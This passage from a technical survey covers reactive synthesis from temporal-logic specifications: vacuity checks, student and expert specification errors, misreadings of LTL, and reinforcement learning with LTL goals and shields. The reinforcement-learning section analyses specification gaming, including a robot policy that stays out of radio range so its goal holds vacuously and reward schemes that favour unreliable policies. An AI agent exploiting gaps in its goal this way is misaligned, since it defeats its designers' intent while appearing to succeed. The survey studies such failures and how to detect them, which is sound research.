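Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier study of a real hardware block with fifty formulas. In one set of seventeen, nine were redundant because the others implied them. This is only one block, but it shows that redundancy occurs in practice. Fisman and colleagues suggest that it often arises when several people write different parts of a specification. One person may require a result in the first operating mode and another may require it in the second, while a third states that the system is always in one of the two modes. Together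 they have required the result infinitely often in any mode, perhaps without noticing.

Other cases are plain errors. A beginner who wants to say that an error signal stays on forever might write

G(error → (error U error))

The operator U is satisfied if its right side holds now, so error U error means the same as error, and the formula is always true. A realizability check cannot catch this mistake, because every controller satisfies the formula. It does catch another of their examples, where a misplaced negation produces a formula that requires a request at every step, which no controller can ensure.

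Some redundancy is worth keeping. The writers of the two mode rules may expect to refine them separately later or to add a third mode. Fisman and colleagues accept this reason but say that the simpler formula is always preferable for synthesis, because it yields a smaller system in less time. That is good advice for the version given to the tool, but riskier for the version that people maintain.

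The AMBA assumption A2 states that the slave is ready infinitely often. If an engineer keeps A2 and adds one of the computed repairs, that the slave is ready at least every second step, the check reports A2 as redundant because the new assumption implies it. But a slower slave would force the engineer to withdraw the new assumption, and if A2 had been removed, the arbiter would again be unrealizable.

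### Synthesizing less vacuous controllers

Even a specification without redundancy can lead to a controller that ignores part of it. In *Vacuity in synthesis*, Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021) try to prevent this during synthesis. They start with the two-client arbiter without an access signal, for which their tool's smallest solution again alternates grants. To exclude this solution, they require an interesting witness for each part of the specification. For the guarantee about client 1, the controller must have at least one run on which GF g1 fails, meaning that grants to client 1 eventually stop.

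As with cooperative controllers, LTL cannot express this kind of requirement. Bloem and colleagues use bounded synthesis, which fixes the number of states and has a constraint solver choose the transitions and outputs. For each witness, the solver must also mark a path through the controller on which the harder formula fails. To check this, the controller is combined with an automaton that recognizes such failures, and the path must reach the automaton's accepting states infinitely often. Each marked state therefore carries a number, which must fall at each step until the path reaches an accepting state, where it can reset. Since the numbers cannot fall forever, the path must keep reaching accepting states.

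When the witnesses are required, the tool returns an arbiter that is no longer vacuous. It has one run in which client 1 gets no grants and another in which client 2 gets none after the first step. But if neither client ever makes a request, the arbiter still grants client 2 infinitely often.

Bloem and colleagues therefore rank controllers by the input sequences that produce witnesses. One controller is less vacuous than another if it has witnesses for all the same input sequences and for at least one more. Starting from a controller it has already found, the tool can search repeatedly for a less vacuous one until none exists within the chosen number of states. For the arbiter, it finds a controller with at most four states that no controller of any size improves on. In this controller, whenever a client stops making requests, its grants eventually stop.

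This is closer to what a designer wants, but a finite number of unrequested grants doesn't affect the ranking. An arbiter that began with a thousand of them and then behaved sensibly would rank the same as one that behaved sensibly from the start, because both have witnesses for the same inputs.

There may also be no single best controller. In one of Bloem and colleagues' examples, a request at the first step must lead to both grants, g1 and g2, at the next, and without a request at least one grant must follow. The controller sets its outputs before it reads the current input, so it can give only one reply when there was no request. That reply can omit g1, which provides a witness for the rule about g1, or g2, which provides one for the rule about g2, but not both. The two solutions are incomparable, and the choice between them is up to the user.

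For other specifications, every acceptable controller can be made less vacuous. One example is (G r) → F g, which requires a grant if the request stays on forever. A controller can wait k steps before granting, and if the request goes off during that time, the controller never has to grant. Waiting one step longer gives it witnesses for more inputs and makes it less vacuous. Waiting forever would violate the specification, so no acceptable controller is the least vacuous. Controllers that wait longer therefore rank higher, though few designers would want them.

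To test whether the method brings controllers closer to what users intend, Bloem and colleagues removed some of the requirements from three complete specifications of two-client arbiters. From what remained, the tool found controllers that satisfied the full specifications, taking three rounds of improvement in one case, four in another and one in the third. They say this is not guaranteed in general. Synthesis also took longer on average.

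The result is encouraging, but the test favoured the method. In all three arbiters, the missing requirements had kept the arbiter from issuing or holding grants unnecessarily, and a preference for witnesses discourages that kind of behaviour. The method would have been very unlikely to recover a requirement about something that the remaining formulas did not mention.

### Idle clauses and missing clauses

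A vacuity check examines only the clauses already in a specification, but finding one that has no effect can help an engineer notice that another is missing. Without the fairness guarantee G9, for example, the AMBA arbiter can leave the bus with Master 0 forever. If it does, a vacuity check would report that the rules about locked bursts have no effect, and an engineer who asked why would soon notice that nothing required the arbiter to serve any other master. The arbiter satisfies the locked-burst rules by preventing the condition that triggers them, which a trained policy can also learn to do. The check would not have helped with the missing assumptions about HTRANS, because no formula in the first AMBA specification mentioned that signal.

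Coverage analysis changes the controller instead of the formula. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a version in which the tool flips one output in one state and checks whether the controller still satisfies the specification. If it does, the specification did not determine that output. They also describe skeletons, which are controllers that mark such outputs as open so the designer can see which choices the synthesis tool made.

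Coverage can favour the wrong controller, though. The alternating arbiter ignores its inputs, but every output is covered, because removing a grant would starve a client and adding one would grant both clients at once. A sensible arbiter that waits for requests has an uncovered output at the start, because granting client 1 there would break no rule. A designer looking only at coverage would therefore prefer the alternating arbiter, whereas a vacuity check would flag it.

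Vacuity checks are now built into commercial tools. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, part of the documentation for a tool that verifies programs on blockchains, describes a check that adds an assertion of false to each rule. If the rule still passes, no input reaches the assertion, often because the rule's preconditions can't all be true at once. The documentation also covers assertions that are true in every state, the counterpart of a trivial contract in verified code. But it warns that the vacuity check is "not a good measure for coverage" and refers users to mutation testing, which changes the program and tests whether the specification detects the changes. A change that no rule detects may reveal a missing requirement, but someone who knows the program's purpose has to decide whether the changed version is wrong.

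## A semester of specification writing by software students

The mistakes described so far come mostly from papers by specialists, who sometimes introduced them deliberately. *Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma'ayan and Maoz, 2023) describes 20 senior undergraduates who wrote specifications during a 13-week workshop at Tel Aviv University. They had a good background in programming, and more than half already had student jobs as software engineers, but none had experience with formal methods.

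The students used Spectra, a specification language and GR(1) synthesis tool from Maoz's own group. A Spectra user labels each formula as an assumption or a guarantee, and can use shorthand such as counters, operators that refer to the past, and a library of patterns. The students spent the first four weeks learning the language. Their teachers explained what the formulas mean but not how synthesis works, because they wanted to see how engineers would manage with the tool as a black box. The students spent the remaining nine weeks working in teams of two on four tasks.

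| Task | What the controller must do | Median lines | Median assumptions | Median guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | Travel from one point to another around fixed obstacles | 47 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Patrolling robot, three variants | Keep visiting three random locations | 63.5 to 110 | 5.5 to 8.5 | 9 to 18 |
| Cleaning robot | Collect rubbish, stay out of certain areas, manage its energy | 181 | 6 | 29 |
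| Road junction | Run the lights for cars and pedestrians from four directions, also in bad weather and with emergency vehicles | 200.5 | 17 | 30 |

Ma'ayan and Maoz collected 599 versions of 88 specifications and 2,809 messages from the chat channels they shared with the teams. They analysed this material using grounded theory, in which researchers label passages of text and group the labels into themes as they go, instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. When a message mentioned a problem with a particular version, they often opened that version and reran the check themselves.

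### Unrealizable specifications and unreadable explanations

Twelve percent of the specifications the students committed were unrealizable. The rate during writing was probably higher, since the students would have fixed some faulty versions before committing. Unrealizability came up 242 times in the messages and logs, in about a tenth of all discussions.

Five teams found that a small edit could make a realizable specification unrealizable. One team's cleaning robot had a tank counter that kept changing throughout the run, so the students added a guarantee that the counter would stay the same except when it should change. This made the specification unrealizable, and they never found a fix. Other teams learned to add one guarantee at a time and run the realizability check after each addition, as a programmer reruns a test suite. Godhal and colleagues had recommended much the same after specifying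 the AMBA bus.

Unrealizable cores were often useful for finding a conflict. A team working on the junction learned from a core that permanent fog would keep cars waiting forever, so it added the assumption that fog is absent infinitely often. The next core showed the same problem with permanent roadworks, and the team added a similar assumption. The specification was still unrealizable because fog and roadworks could alternate, so that each was absent infinitely often but at least one was always present. The robot on the deck lost in the same way, with a person and a fire alternating. At the junction, the assumption GF(¬fog ∧ ¬roadworks) rules out this alternation, and it is stronger than the two separate assumptions together.

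The explanations became less useful as the specifications grew. One team got a counterstrategy with more than 200 states and said that in such cases it preferred to "change tactics". Another got a core of 14 guarantees scattered across the specification, and each check took at least half an hour, so the team went back to disabling paragraphs and restoring them in different orders. A third team replaced one construct with a counter and an extra variable, which made the specification realizable, and kept the change without knowing what had been wrong. Such a repair is risky because an edit can also make a specification realizable by accidentally weakening a requirement.

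Six of the ten teams also wrote specifications that were not well-separated, meaning that the controller could force the environment to break an assumption. The tool still returns a controller in these cases, so the students usually noticed the problem only when they watched the controller run. One team had assumed that an engine problem is gone whenever the robot is at its starting point. In each step, the environment chooses the input, which includes the engine problem, before the controller chooses the output, which includes the robot's position. The environment would therefore have had to predict that the robot was about to arrive, and a robot with an engine problem could break the assumption by returning to its starting point. The students found the mistake while rereading their simulation code, and changed the assumption so that the problem disappears one step after the robot arrives.

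### Bugs that passed the checks

All participants reported finding bugs in specifications that were realizable, well-separated and, as far as they knew, correct. The controllers did what the formulas required, but the formulas did not express what the students wanted. One team committed a version with the note that it "is realizable & well separated, but still not behaving as expected".

Such bugs often came from confusion about who is responsible for a rule. One team wrote the rules for a freeze mode as assumptions when they should have been guarantees. The mistake affected neither realizability nor well-separation, which the team said made the faulty lines hard to notice.

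Another team made the same swap in its specification for a patrolling robot, which was supposed to return to square (0,0) immediately if its engine developed a problem. The students wrote this rule as a trigger, a Spectra construct that requires one sequence of events to follow another, and labelled it an assumption. In simulation, the robot sometimes kept visiting its targets with a faulty engine. Spectra prints a warning when the environment breaks an assumption, and the students saw that this could happen at the first step. After "lots of trial and error" they relabelled the rule as a guarantee, and the robot behaved as they wanted.

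The rule makes the controller drive the robot home if it is written as a guarantee, but as an assumption it requires nothing of the controller and frees it from its other guarantees if the robot is somewhere else. A realizability check cannot detect this swap, because removing a guarantee and adding an assumption can only make a specification easier to realize. A well-separation check may catch some of these swaps, because a robot that controls its own position can often break an assumption about that position, but it did not catch the freeze mode.

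The teams therefore had to find such bugs by running their controllers. Spectra includes a tool for stepping through a controller, as a debugger steps through a program, and four teams used it to try out cases they had thought of. It worked well for small specifications but was hard to use with many variables. All the teams relied mainly on simulations they programmed themselves, usually with random inputs from the environment.

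Random simulation often misses faults that depend on unusual events. One team watched the screen until the situation it wanted to check arose. It reported that some problems appeared only once in many runs, after it had already accepted the faulty parts and built on them. If a fault appears in one run out of a hundred, a team that watches fifty runs has about a 60% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One team changed the probabilities in its simulation to make rare events more frequent. Two others wrote scenarios by hand, for example to make sure that the cleaning robot would cross all of a zone marked in orange.

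Handwritten scenarios cover only the cases somebody thought of. The simulated environment also has to satisfy the specification's assumptions, because the guarantees no longer apply once an assumption is broken. The students wrote both the environment and the assumptions, so a team that misunderstood the task could easily make the same mistake in both and see nothing wrong.

Ma'ayan and Maoz do not count these bugs or rate how serious they were, so we know only that every team had some. The results describe teams rather than individual students. The participants all came from one university, used one tool, and were taught by its developers. Their grades depended mainly on taking part and documenting their work, which may have encouraged them to report problems. The study also had no comparison group writing the same controllers in an ordinary programming language, and such a group might have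 produced as many bugs or more. One team thought ordinary programming would have been much easier for every task except the junction, where nearly every rule depended on the environment.

### The same trouble among experts

Inexperience is only part of the explanation. Maoz and Ringert had published a method for using specification patterns in GR(1) before they reported on the forklift robot in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*. Their false assumption about corners was one of several problems. An early version also contained these two assumptions:

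- if the forklift stands still, the reading of its station sensor does not change;
- if it drives forward, it eventually leaves the station.

Each of them sounds harmless, but the synthesized forklift drove forward at a station and, if it was still there one step later, stopped forever. Its sensor reading could then no longer change, so the environment could never fulfil the second assumption. Maoz and Ringert discovered this by having their tool label each of the controller's moves with its reason, such as preventing an assumption from coming true. That controller had 80 states, while the final ones had 3,412 and 2,888, too many to inspect by hand.

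The first assumption failed on the real robot. The second version of the forklift read its sensors continuously while moving, and its readings were less reliable. Sometimes the sensor detected a station where there was none. The forklift stopped to unload, and the next reading showed no station, which broke the assumption. From then on the robot did nothing but stop. In other runs, a flickering distance sensor broke an assumption about how many obstacles the robot would meet between stations, and the forklift kept driving forward without stopping for obstacles.

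Maoz and Ringert also struggled with a counterstrategy of 3,735 states. The program they generated for exploring it was too large to compile, and printing the counterstrategy with full information used up the computer's memory. They worked through a plain text version by hand and found that the environment was confirming the same lifting action twice in a row. In their specification, each confirmation toggled a variable that recorded whether the forklift was loaded, so the second confirmation switched it back. They had allowed a confirmation only while the controller was waiting for one, but the variable that recorded the waiting turned off one step too late. They fixed the problem by forbidding two consecutive confirmations. Expertise and patience did help, since a team of students had given up on a far smaller counterstrategy.

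Maoz and Ringert found patterns very helpful and said that patterns made them more confident that the formulas matched their intentions, but several student teams found the same kind of patterns unclear. They did not know, for instance, whether "P becomes true after Q" refers to the current step or the next, or whether P then has to stay true. Some teams stopped using patterns altogether.

*Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (Ryzhyk and Walker, 2016) describes several years of work on Termite, a tool that synthesizes device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. Ryzhyk and Walker tried to generate drivers fully automatically, but the results were consistently unsatisfactory. They illustrate one of the reasons with a jukebox in which a mechanical arm moves records between a rotating drum and a turntable. The goal is that infinitely often no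 customer's selection is waiting. The first synthesized controller met this goal but left the last record on the turntable, so the next customer had to wait while the arm put it away.

They could have added a requirement about this to the specification, but they found such additions awkward and error-prone. Termite instead lets the user edit the generated code. The user inserts one command that returns the record to the drum, and the tool checks the change against the specification and generates the remaining code to fit it. This is convenient, but the new requirement exists only in the code, so anyone who later synthesizes a controller from the specification alone may get the old behaviour back.

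Ryzhyk and Walker synthesized eight drivers with Termite, which produced 60% to 90% of the code without help. The specifications were about four to thirteen times as long as the resulting code. The webcam specification, for example, had 487 lines and the driver had 113. Ryzhyk and Walker conclude that synthesis saves work only if developers can reuse specifications, for instance by describing an operating system once for all network drivers. They also conclude that synthesizing a driver takes much the same knowledge as writing one. Termite's debugger is also a game against a counterstrategy, and in the worst case the user writes the entire controller before finding the fault. Like the students, Ryzhyk and Walker recommend adding features one at a time.

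### Reading and writing temporal logic

These accounts do not separate mistakes about the system from mistakes about the logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tests understanding of the logic alone. The project began after a robotics talk whose short introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Participants explained formulas in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and decided whether given sequences of steps satisfied a formula. The sentences described something very simple, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Many of the questions came from an initial round with 90 students. The next three rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who thought aloud.

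Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later gave similar questions to five more groups (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). Three of the groups knew LTL and also had to give answers for a variant of it in which every sequence ends. One of these three was mostly people attending a research symposium on that variant. The other two groups were students new to temporal logic in a course on embedded systems.

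| Group | Wrong when explaining a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (Greenman and colleagues, first study) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (first study) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud (first study) | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students, 2023 (Greenman and colleagues, later study) | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, 2024 (later study) | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium participants and colleagues (later study) | 20% | 34% |
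| 31 novices who had only a textbook (later study) | 48% | 66% |
| 24 novices after a lecture (later study) | 39% | 63% |

Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and users of synthesis have to write them. The error rates are not estimates of the share of wrong formulas in real specifications, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already exposed misunderstandings, and the participants had no tools to test their answers. But the questions were much simpler than specifying a bus arbiter, and even the researchers got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong.

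In the first study, the most frequent writing error was a missing G. Without it, the arbiter's guarantee G(r1 → F g1) becomes r1 → F g1, which applies only to a request at the first step. Another error was common among experts. Asked for a formula to say that the red light is on in exactly one state, some wrote

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This formula is true whenever red is on at some point and then stays off forever, even if red went on and off many times before that. A correct answer is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). The people who made this mistake seem to read F as meaning the first time red comes on. The first study found the same misreading in a published robotics paper, and 14 people in the later study made the mistake on this question.

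Both errors make a guarantee easier to satisfy. Like a rule written as an assumption, they leave a realizable specification realizable, so synthesis goes ahead without a warning. Novices also made errors that make a guarantee harder to satisfy. For "red cannot stay on for three states in a row", several wrote G(¬X X X red), apparently thinking that three X's cover three steps. X X X refers only to the third step ahead, so the formula forbids red at every step from the fourth onwards.

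Reading errors often involved U. Half of the 57 students and nine of the eleven who thought aloud believed p U q could be true even if q never holds, which is the meaning of the weak until, W. Specialists can make mistakes with U too. *Little Tricky Logic* describes (G red) U ¬red, which some students wrote, as unsatisfiable, but it holds whenever red is off at the first step.

The notation contributed to some of these errors. In the first study, some students used a language in which X is written "after", and a few wrote "Red after (not Red)" as they would in English. The tool accepted this and inserted an invisible "and" between the two parts. The maintainers of Alloy, a related modelling language, have since agreed to reject such formulas. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, used the catalogue of errors to build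 a program that gives learners exercises adapted to their weaknesses.

### Judging whether a specification is good enough

Reviewing a specification is harder than explaining a formula, because the reviewer must decide whether all the behaviour the specification allows is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people on this with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team must fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting any of the red players, who never move. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification for blue's plans. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, which is similar to LTL but has numerical values and time limits. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

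Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were mostly right about valid specifications and mostly wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data and found signs of the same bias.

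Neither translating the formulas into English nor drawing them as decision trees measurably improved the answers, although participants preferred the English. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than the papers' own authors.

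In *STL*, a sequel from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples helps reviewers. They had 55 people judge specifications for a similar game. Two groups had to draw three paths that met a specification and won the game before calling it valid, or one path that met it and lost before calling it invalid. One of these groups also learned from a monitoring program whether each path really met the specification. The two groups scored 66% and 67%, and a control group that drew nothing scored 62%, but the difference was not statistically significant. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 45%, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three.

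A computer could have answered the questions in both games, since it is easy to program what counts as winning. The researchers used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are harder to write down, such as that a robot should finish its task safely. A tool cannot check a specification against an intention like this, so a reviewer has to notice the bad plan that the formulas allow.

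## Reinforcement learning from temporal-logic goals

By trial and error, a reinforcement-learning algorithm may find a bad plan that a formula allows and that a human reviewer can overlook. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each step it takes in an environment, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward. Choosing rewards that produce the intended behaviour is hard, so some researchers write the goal in LTL and let a program derive the rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, point out that several standard training tasks have very short formulas. The formula for balancing a pole on a cart is `G up`, the one for driving a car up a mountain is `F goal`, and the one for swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is `F G up`.

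Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. The learning algorithm can try actions but is not given these probabilities.

### From formula to reward

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method. A program translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment, attaches rewards to the combination and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) illustrates this with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once:

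¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p)

The automaton for this formula has three states, for no visit yet, one visit, and more than one. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton eventually stays in the second state forever. Each state of the combination, called the product, pairs the car's position with a state of the automaton, so being on the road before the visit and being on the road after it are different states. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step at which the automaton is in the second state and 0 otherwise. A car that stops for petrol exactly once has a long-run average reward of 1, and a car that never stops, or stops more than once, has an average of 0.

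The rewards have to depend on the automaton's memory. If they depended only on the car's current move, a car that visited the station once would have the same long-run average reward as one that never did, because both spend all but a few steps on the road. A reward function with this kind of memory is called a reward machine.

### Rewards that favour the wrong policy

Most learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards instead of an average, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose the formula is F goal, the agent earns 1 when it first reaches the goal, and γ is 0.99. The first of two routes reaches the goal at the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never does. The second always reaches it after 100 steps. The first has a value of about 0.5 and the second 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the agent learns to take the route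 that fails half the time. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the agent choose the safe route, but it makes the same error again if that route takes 1,000 steps.

Alur and colleagues prove that, for goals as simple as reaching or avoiding a state, no discounted reward guarantees that the policy maximizing it is also best for the goal under all transition probabilities. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history. Some translations work when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on transition probabilities that the algorithm is not given.

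Maximizing long-run average reward works for reaching and avoiding states, but with GF b it can favor an action that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever b holds. One action leads with probability 0.9 to a place where b always holds, and otherwise to a dead end where b never holds. Another leads to a place where b holds at every tenth step. The first action has an expected average reward of 0.9 and the second 0.1, although only the second is certain to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues show that every reward machine that reads only whether b holds favors the wrong behavior in some environment.

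Earlier work left open whether a reward machine with more information could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that one can, for all of LTL, using a machine that also reads the environment's states and the agent's actions. The machine gives a long-run average reward of 1 to runs that settle into one of a fixed list of acceptable patterns, however rarely b holds within the pattern. An algorithm can then approach the best policy by solving a series of discounted problems with γ closer and closer to 1.

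### One random environment instead of every environment

Even a perfect translation changes the problem, because a synthesis tool looks for a controller that satisfies the specification for every input sequence, while a learning algorithm maximises the probability of satisfying it in one stochastic environment.

The two-client arbiter's original specification is unrealizable because the environment can make a request and then keep access off forever, but training can make the task look easy. Suppose we train an arbiter in a simulator that turns access on with probability 0.1 at each step. A policy that grants all waiting requests whenever access is on never breaks the access rule. The probability that a request is still waiting after n steps is 0.9^n, which tends to zero, so the arbiter eventually grants every request with probability 1. The mean wait is 10 steps, counting the step of the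 request, and about one request in a hundred waits longer than 44 steps.

The input sequence that defeats every arbiter still exists, but it has probability zero in the simulator, so GF a is in effect an unwritten assumption of the training. A synthesis tool would have returned no controller, and the designer would have had to add the assumption and could have asked whether it was true of the real device. If access stops coming after training, the arbiter leaves every later request unanswered, a risk that did not show in its training score.

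Making access rarer in the simulator would not expose the problem. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that the states from which an agent can succeed with probability 1 depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If access came on with probability 0.0001 at each step, the mean wait would be 10,000 steps, but the arbiter would still have a perfect score, because the score falls only when the probability is exactly zero.

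Unlike ordinary synthesis, training on random inputs has the advantage of favouring controllers that never give up, which Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues asked for. Such synthesis rejects the goal GF(o ∧ X i), but in a simulator that turns the input i on at random, a policy that keeps the output o on achieves the goal with probability 1.

### The policy that hides from calls

Suppose a robot must answer every call, written G(call → F answer). If it stays within radio range, it receives one call during its mission and answers it with probability 0.95. If it stays out of range, it receives no calls, so the formula holds vacuously with probability 1. The optimal policy is therefore to stay out of range. This policy also earns a reward at every step, because the automaton is in an accepting state whenever no call is waiting.

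Synthesis can also produce a controller that always avoids calls, but if another controller always answers them, both are acceptable and the tool may return either. A learning algorithm compares policies by their probability of satisfying the goal, so any chance of failing to answer a call makes avoidance strictly better. Improving the algorithm makes it more likely to find the policy that avoids calls.

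Requiring the robot to stay in range solves the problem for a mission with one call, but not for a mission in which calls keep coming. A robot that answers each call with probability 0.95, independently of the others, answers 14 in a row only about 49% of the time. If the calls never stop, it will miss one with probability 1, and a single missed call violates the formula. A robot that answers 95% of its calls therefore scores zero, the same as one that answers none, so training on this score does not favor the more reliable robot. The designer needs a goal that counts missed calls or covers a limited period.

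Applying the vacuity test from hardware verification to the trained policy can detect the hiding robot. Replacing "answer" with false gives G ¬call, and a policy that satisfies this formula in nearly every test run has probably learned to avoid calls.

### What finitely many samples can guarantee

Even when the formula expresses the intended goal, the algorithm has to find a good policy from a limited number of attempts. A common standard is PAC, or "probably approximately correct". The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities.

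Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn an LTL goal to this standard in every environment if and only if the goal is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. The formula a ∧ X a is finitary because two steps settle it. F goal and G safe are not, because after any number of steps a run may still reach the goal for the first time or violate safety for the first time.

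The proof uses two environments in which the agent starts in a state g. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The second is identical except that the two actions are swapped. The agent would reach the goal with probability 1 by repeating the right action, but it has no evidence about which action is right until it leaves g. Any policy's chances of success in the two environments add up to 1, so a policy that is nearly optimal in one must do badly in the other.

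This leads to a lower bound on the number of samples N:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues show that for any formula that is not finitary, one can label the states of two such environments so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the goal. When they tested existing algorithms with p from 0.1 down to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a good policy rose steeply as p fell.

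Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety goals. In their example, the agent can stay in one safe state or move permanently to another. In one environment, the first state is safe forever and the second has a tiny chance of failure at each step. In the other environment, the risks are reversed. If the chance of failure is one in a million, then in a thousand steps of training the agent will almost never see evidence of which environment it is in, yet the best policy for each environment eventually fails with probability 1 in the other.

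These theorems are about the worst possible environment, so an algorithm may still do well in a particular one. A designer who wants a guarantee can make the goal finitary by setting deadlines and limiting the mission's length, but this can change the goal considerably. If our arbiter must grant each request within 44 steps, it has about a 38% chance of meeting the deadline for all of 100 widely spaced requests. Without a limit on the number of requests, its chance is zero, although it satisfied the original goal with probability 1.

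### Learning without knowing the smallest probability

In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) attribute the impossibility result mainly to the learner not knowing the smallest nonzero transition probability. If the user supplies a lower bound on it, their algorithm can learn which transitions are possible and reduce the goal to reaching good states while avoiding bad ones. They measure its progress by regret, the total amount by which the policies' chances of success fall short of the best possible across all training episodes. After K episodes the regret grows roughly like √K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

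Palasamudram and colleagues don't need this number because their algorithm guesses it. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^k. It then looks for a policy within 1/2^k of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2^k. Eventually the guess is low enough and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so every successful stage returns an optimal policy. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy it returns is therefore optimal, which is more than the 2024 translation to average rewards guarantees. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that stage.

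In tests on nine standard problems, the median problem had an optimal policy by stage 2. But in the problem that Palasamudram and colleagues discuss in detail, the computed bounds on the chance of success only began to converge around stage 16. A user who waited for the bounds to converge would have kept training long after the policy was optimal.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal sample bounds for constrained goals in which something must happen infinitely often, but it needs a simulator that can sample any action in any state. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues the work on long-run averages, while *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proposes a more flexible scheme of rewards and discounts for the product. *Q-Learning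 for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies an algorithm that, unlike the staged method, does not build a model of the environment. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) adds an opponent, which brings learning closer to synthesis. All these methods take the formula as given, so none of them would keep the radio robot from hiding.

### Shields and their assumptions

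A shield limits what the agent can do, whatever its rewards are. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) traces formal shields to 2015 work by Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues. In 2018, Bloem, Könighofer and others combined shields with deep reinforcement learning. To build a GR(1) shield, a synthesis tool solves the game for the specification and keeps the whole winning region instead of a single strategy. While the agent runs, a program translates its situation and proposed action into the specification's variables. The shield allows any action that keeps the game inside the winning region and replaces any other. The agent can still choose among the allowed actions to increase its reward.

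The shield relies on the same assumptions as a synthesized controller. The shield's designer usually writes a simplified model of the environment in advance. If the real environment differs from that model, the shield may block useful actions, allow dangerous ones, or leave the agent with no legal action.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that their shield keeps every liveness goal achievable, but say that it does not enforce these goals. Even when the assumptions hold, it would not stop an arbiter from refusing every request, or the radio robot from hiding.

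### Repairing a shield while the agent runs

The 2025 paper also describes a method meant to keep a shield useful after an assumption fails. A monitoring program checks each step against the assumptions, and if one is violated, it pauses the agent and starts a repair. A program that learns logical rules first weakens the assumptions so that they allow what just happened. The synthesis tool Spectra then checks whether the original guarantees are still realizable. If they are, Spectra produces a new shield and the agent continues. Otherwise Spectra returns a counterstrategy, which the learning program uses to weaken the guarantees, repeating this step if necessary until the specification is realizable.

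Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable, allows the observed behaviour, and has assumptions and guarantees no stronger than the original ones. The proof does not limit how much weaker the guarantees can become, though the search tries small changes first. They concede that repairs could become a bottleneck if the specification is large or its assumptions fail often.

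Their first test returns to the mine pump and its assumption that high water and methane never occur together. The agents train in a simulator where this assumption holds, then operate in one where it doesn't. The repair deletes the assumption and requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues could instead have weakened the rule against pumping in methane, but they kept it because of the danger of an explosion.

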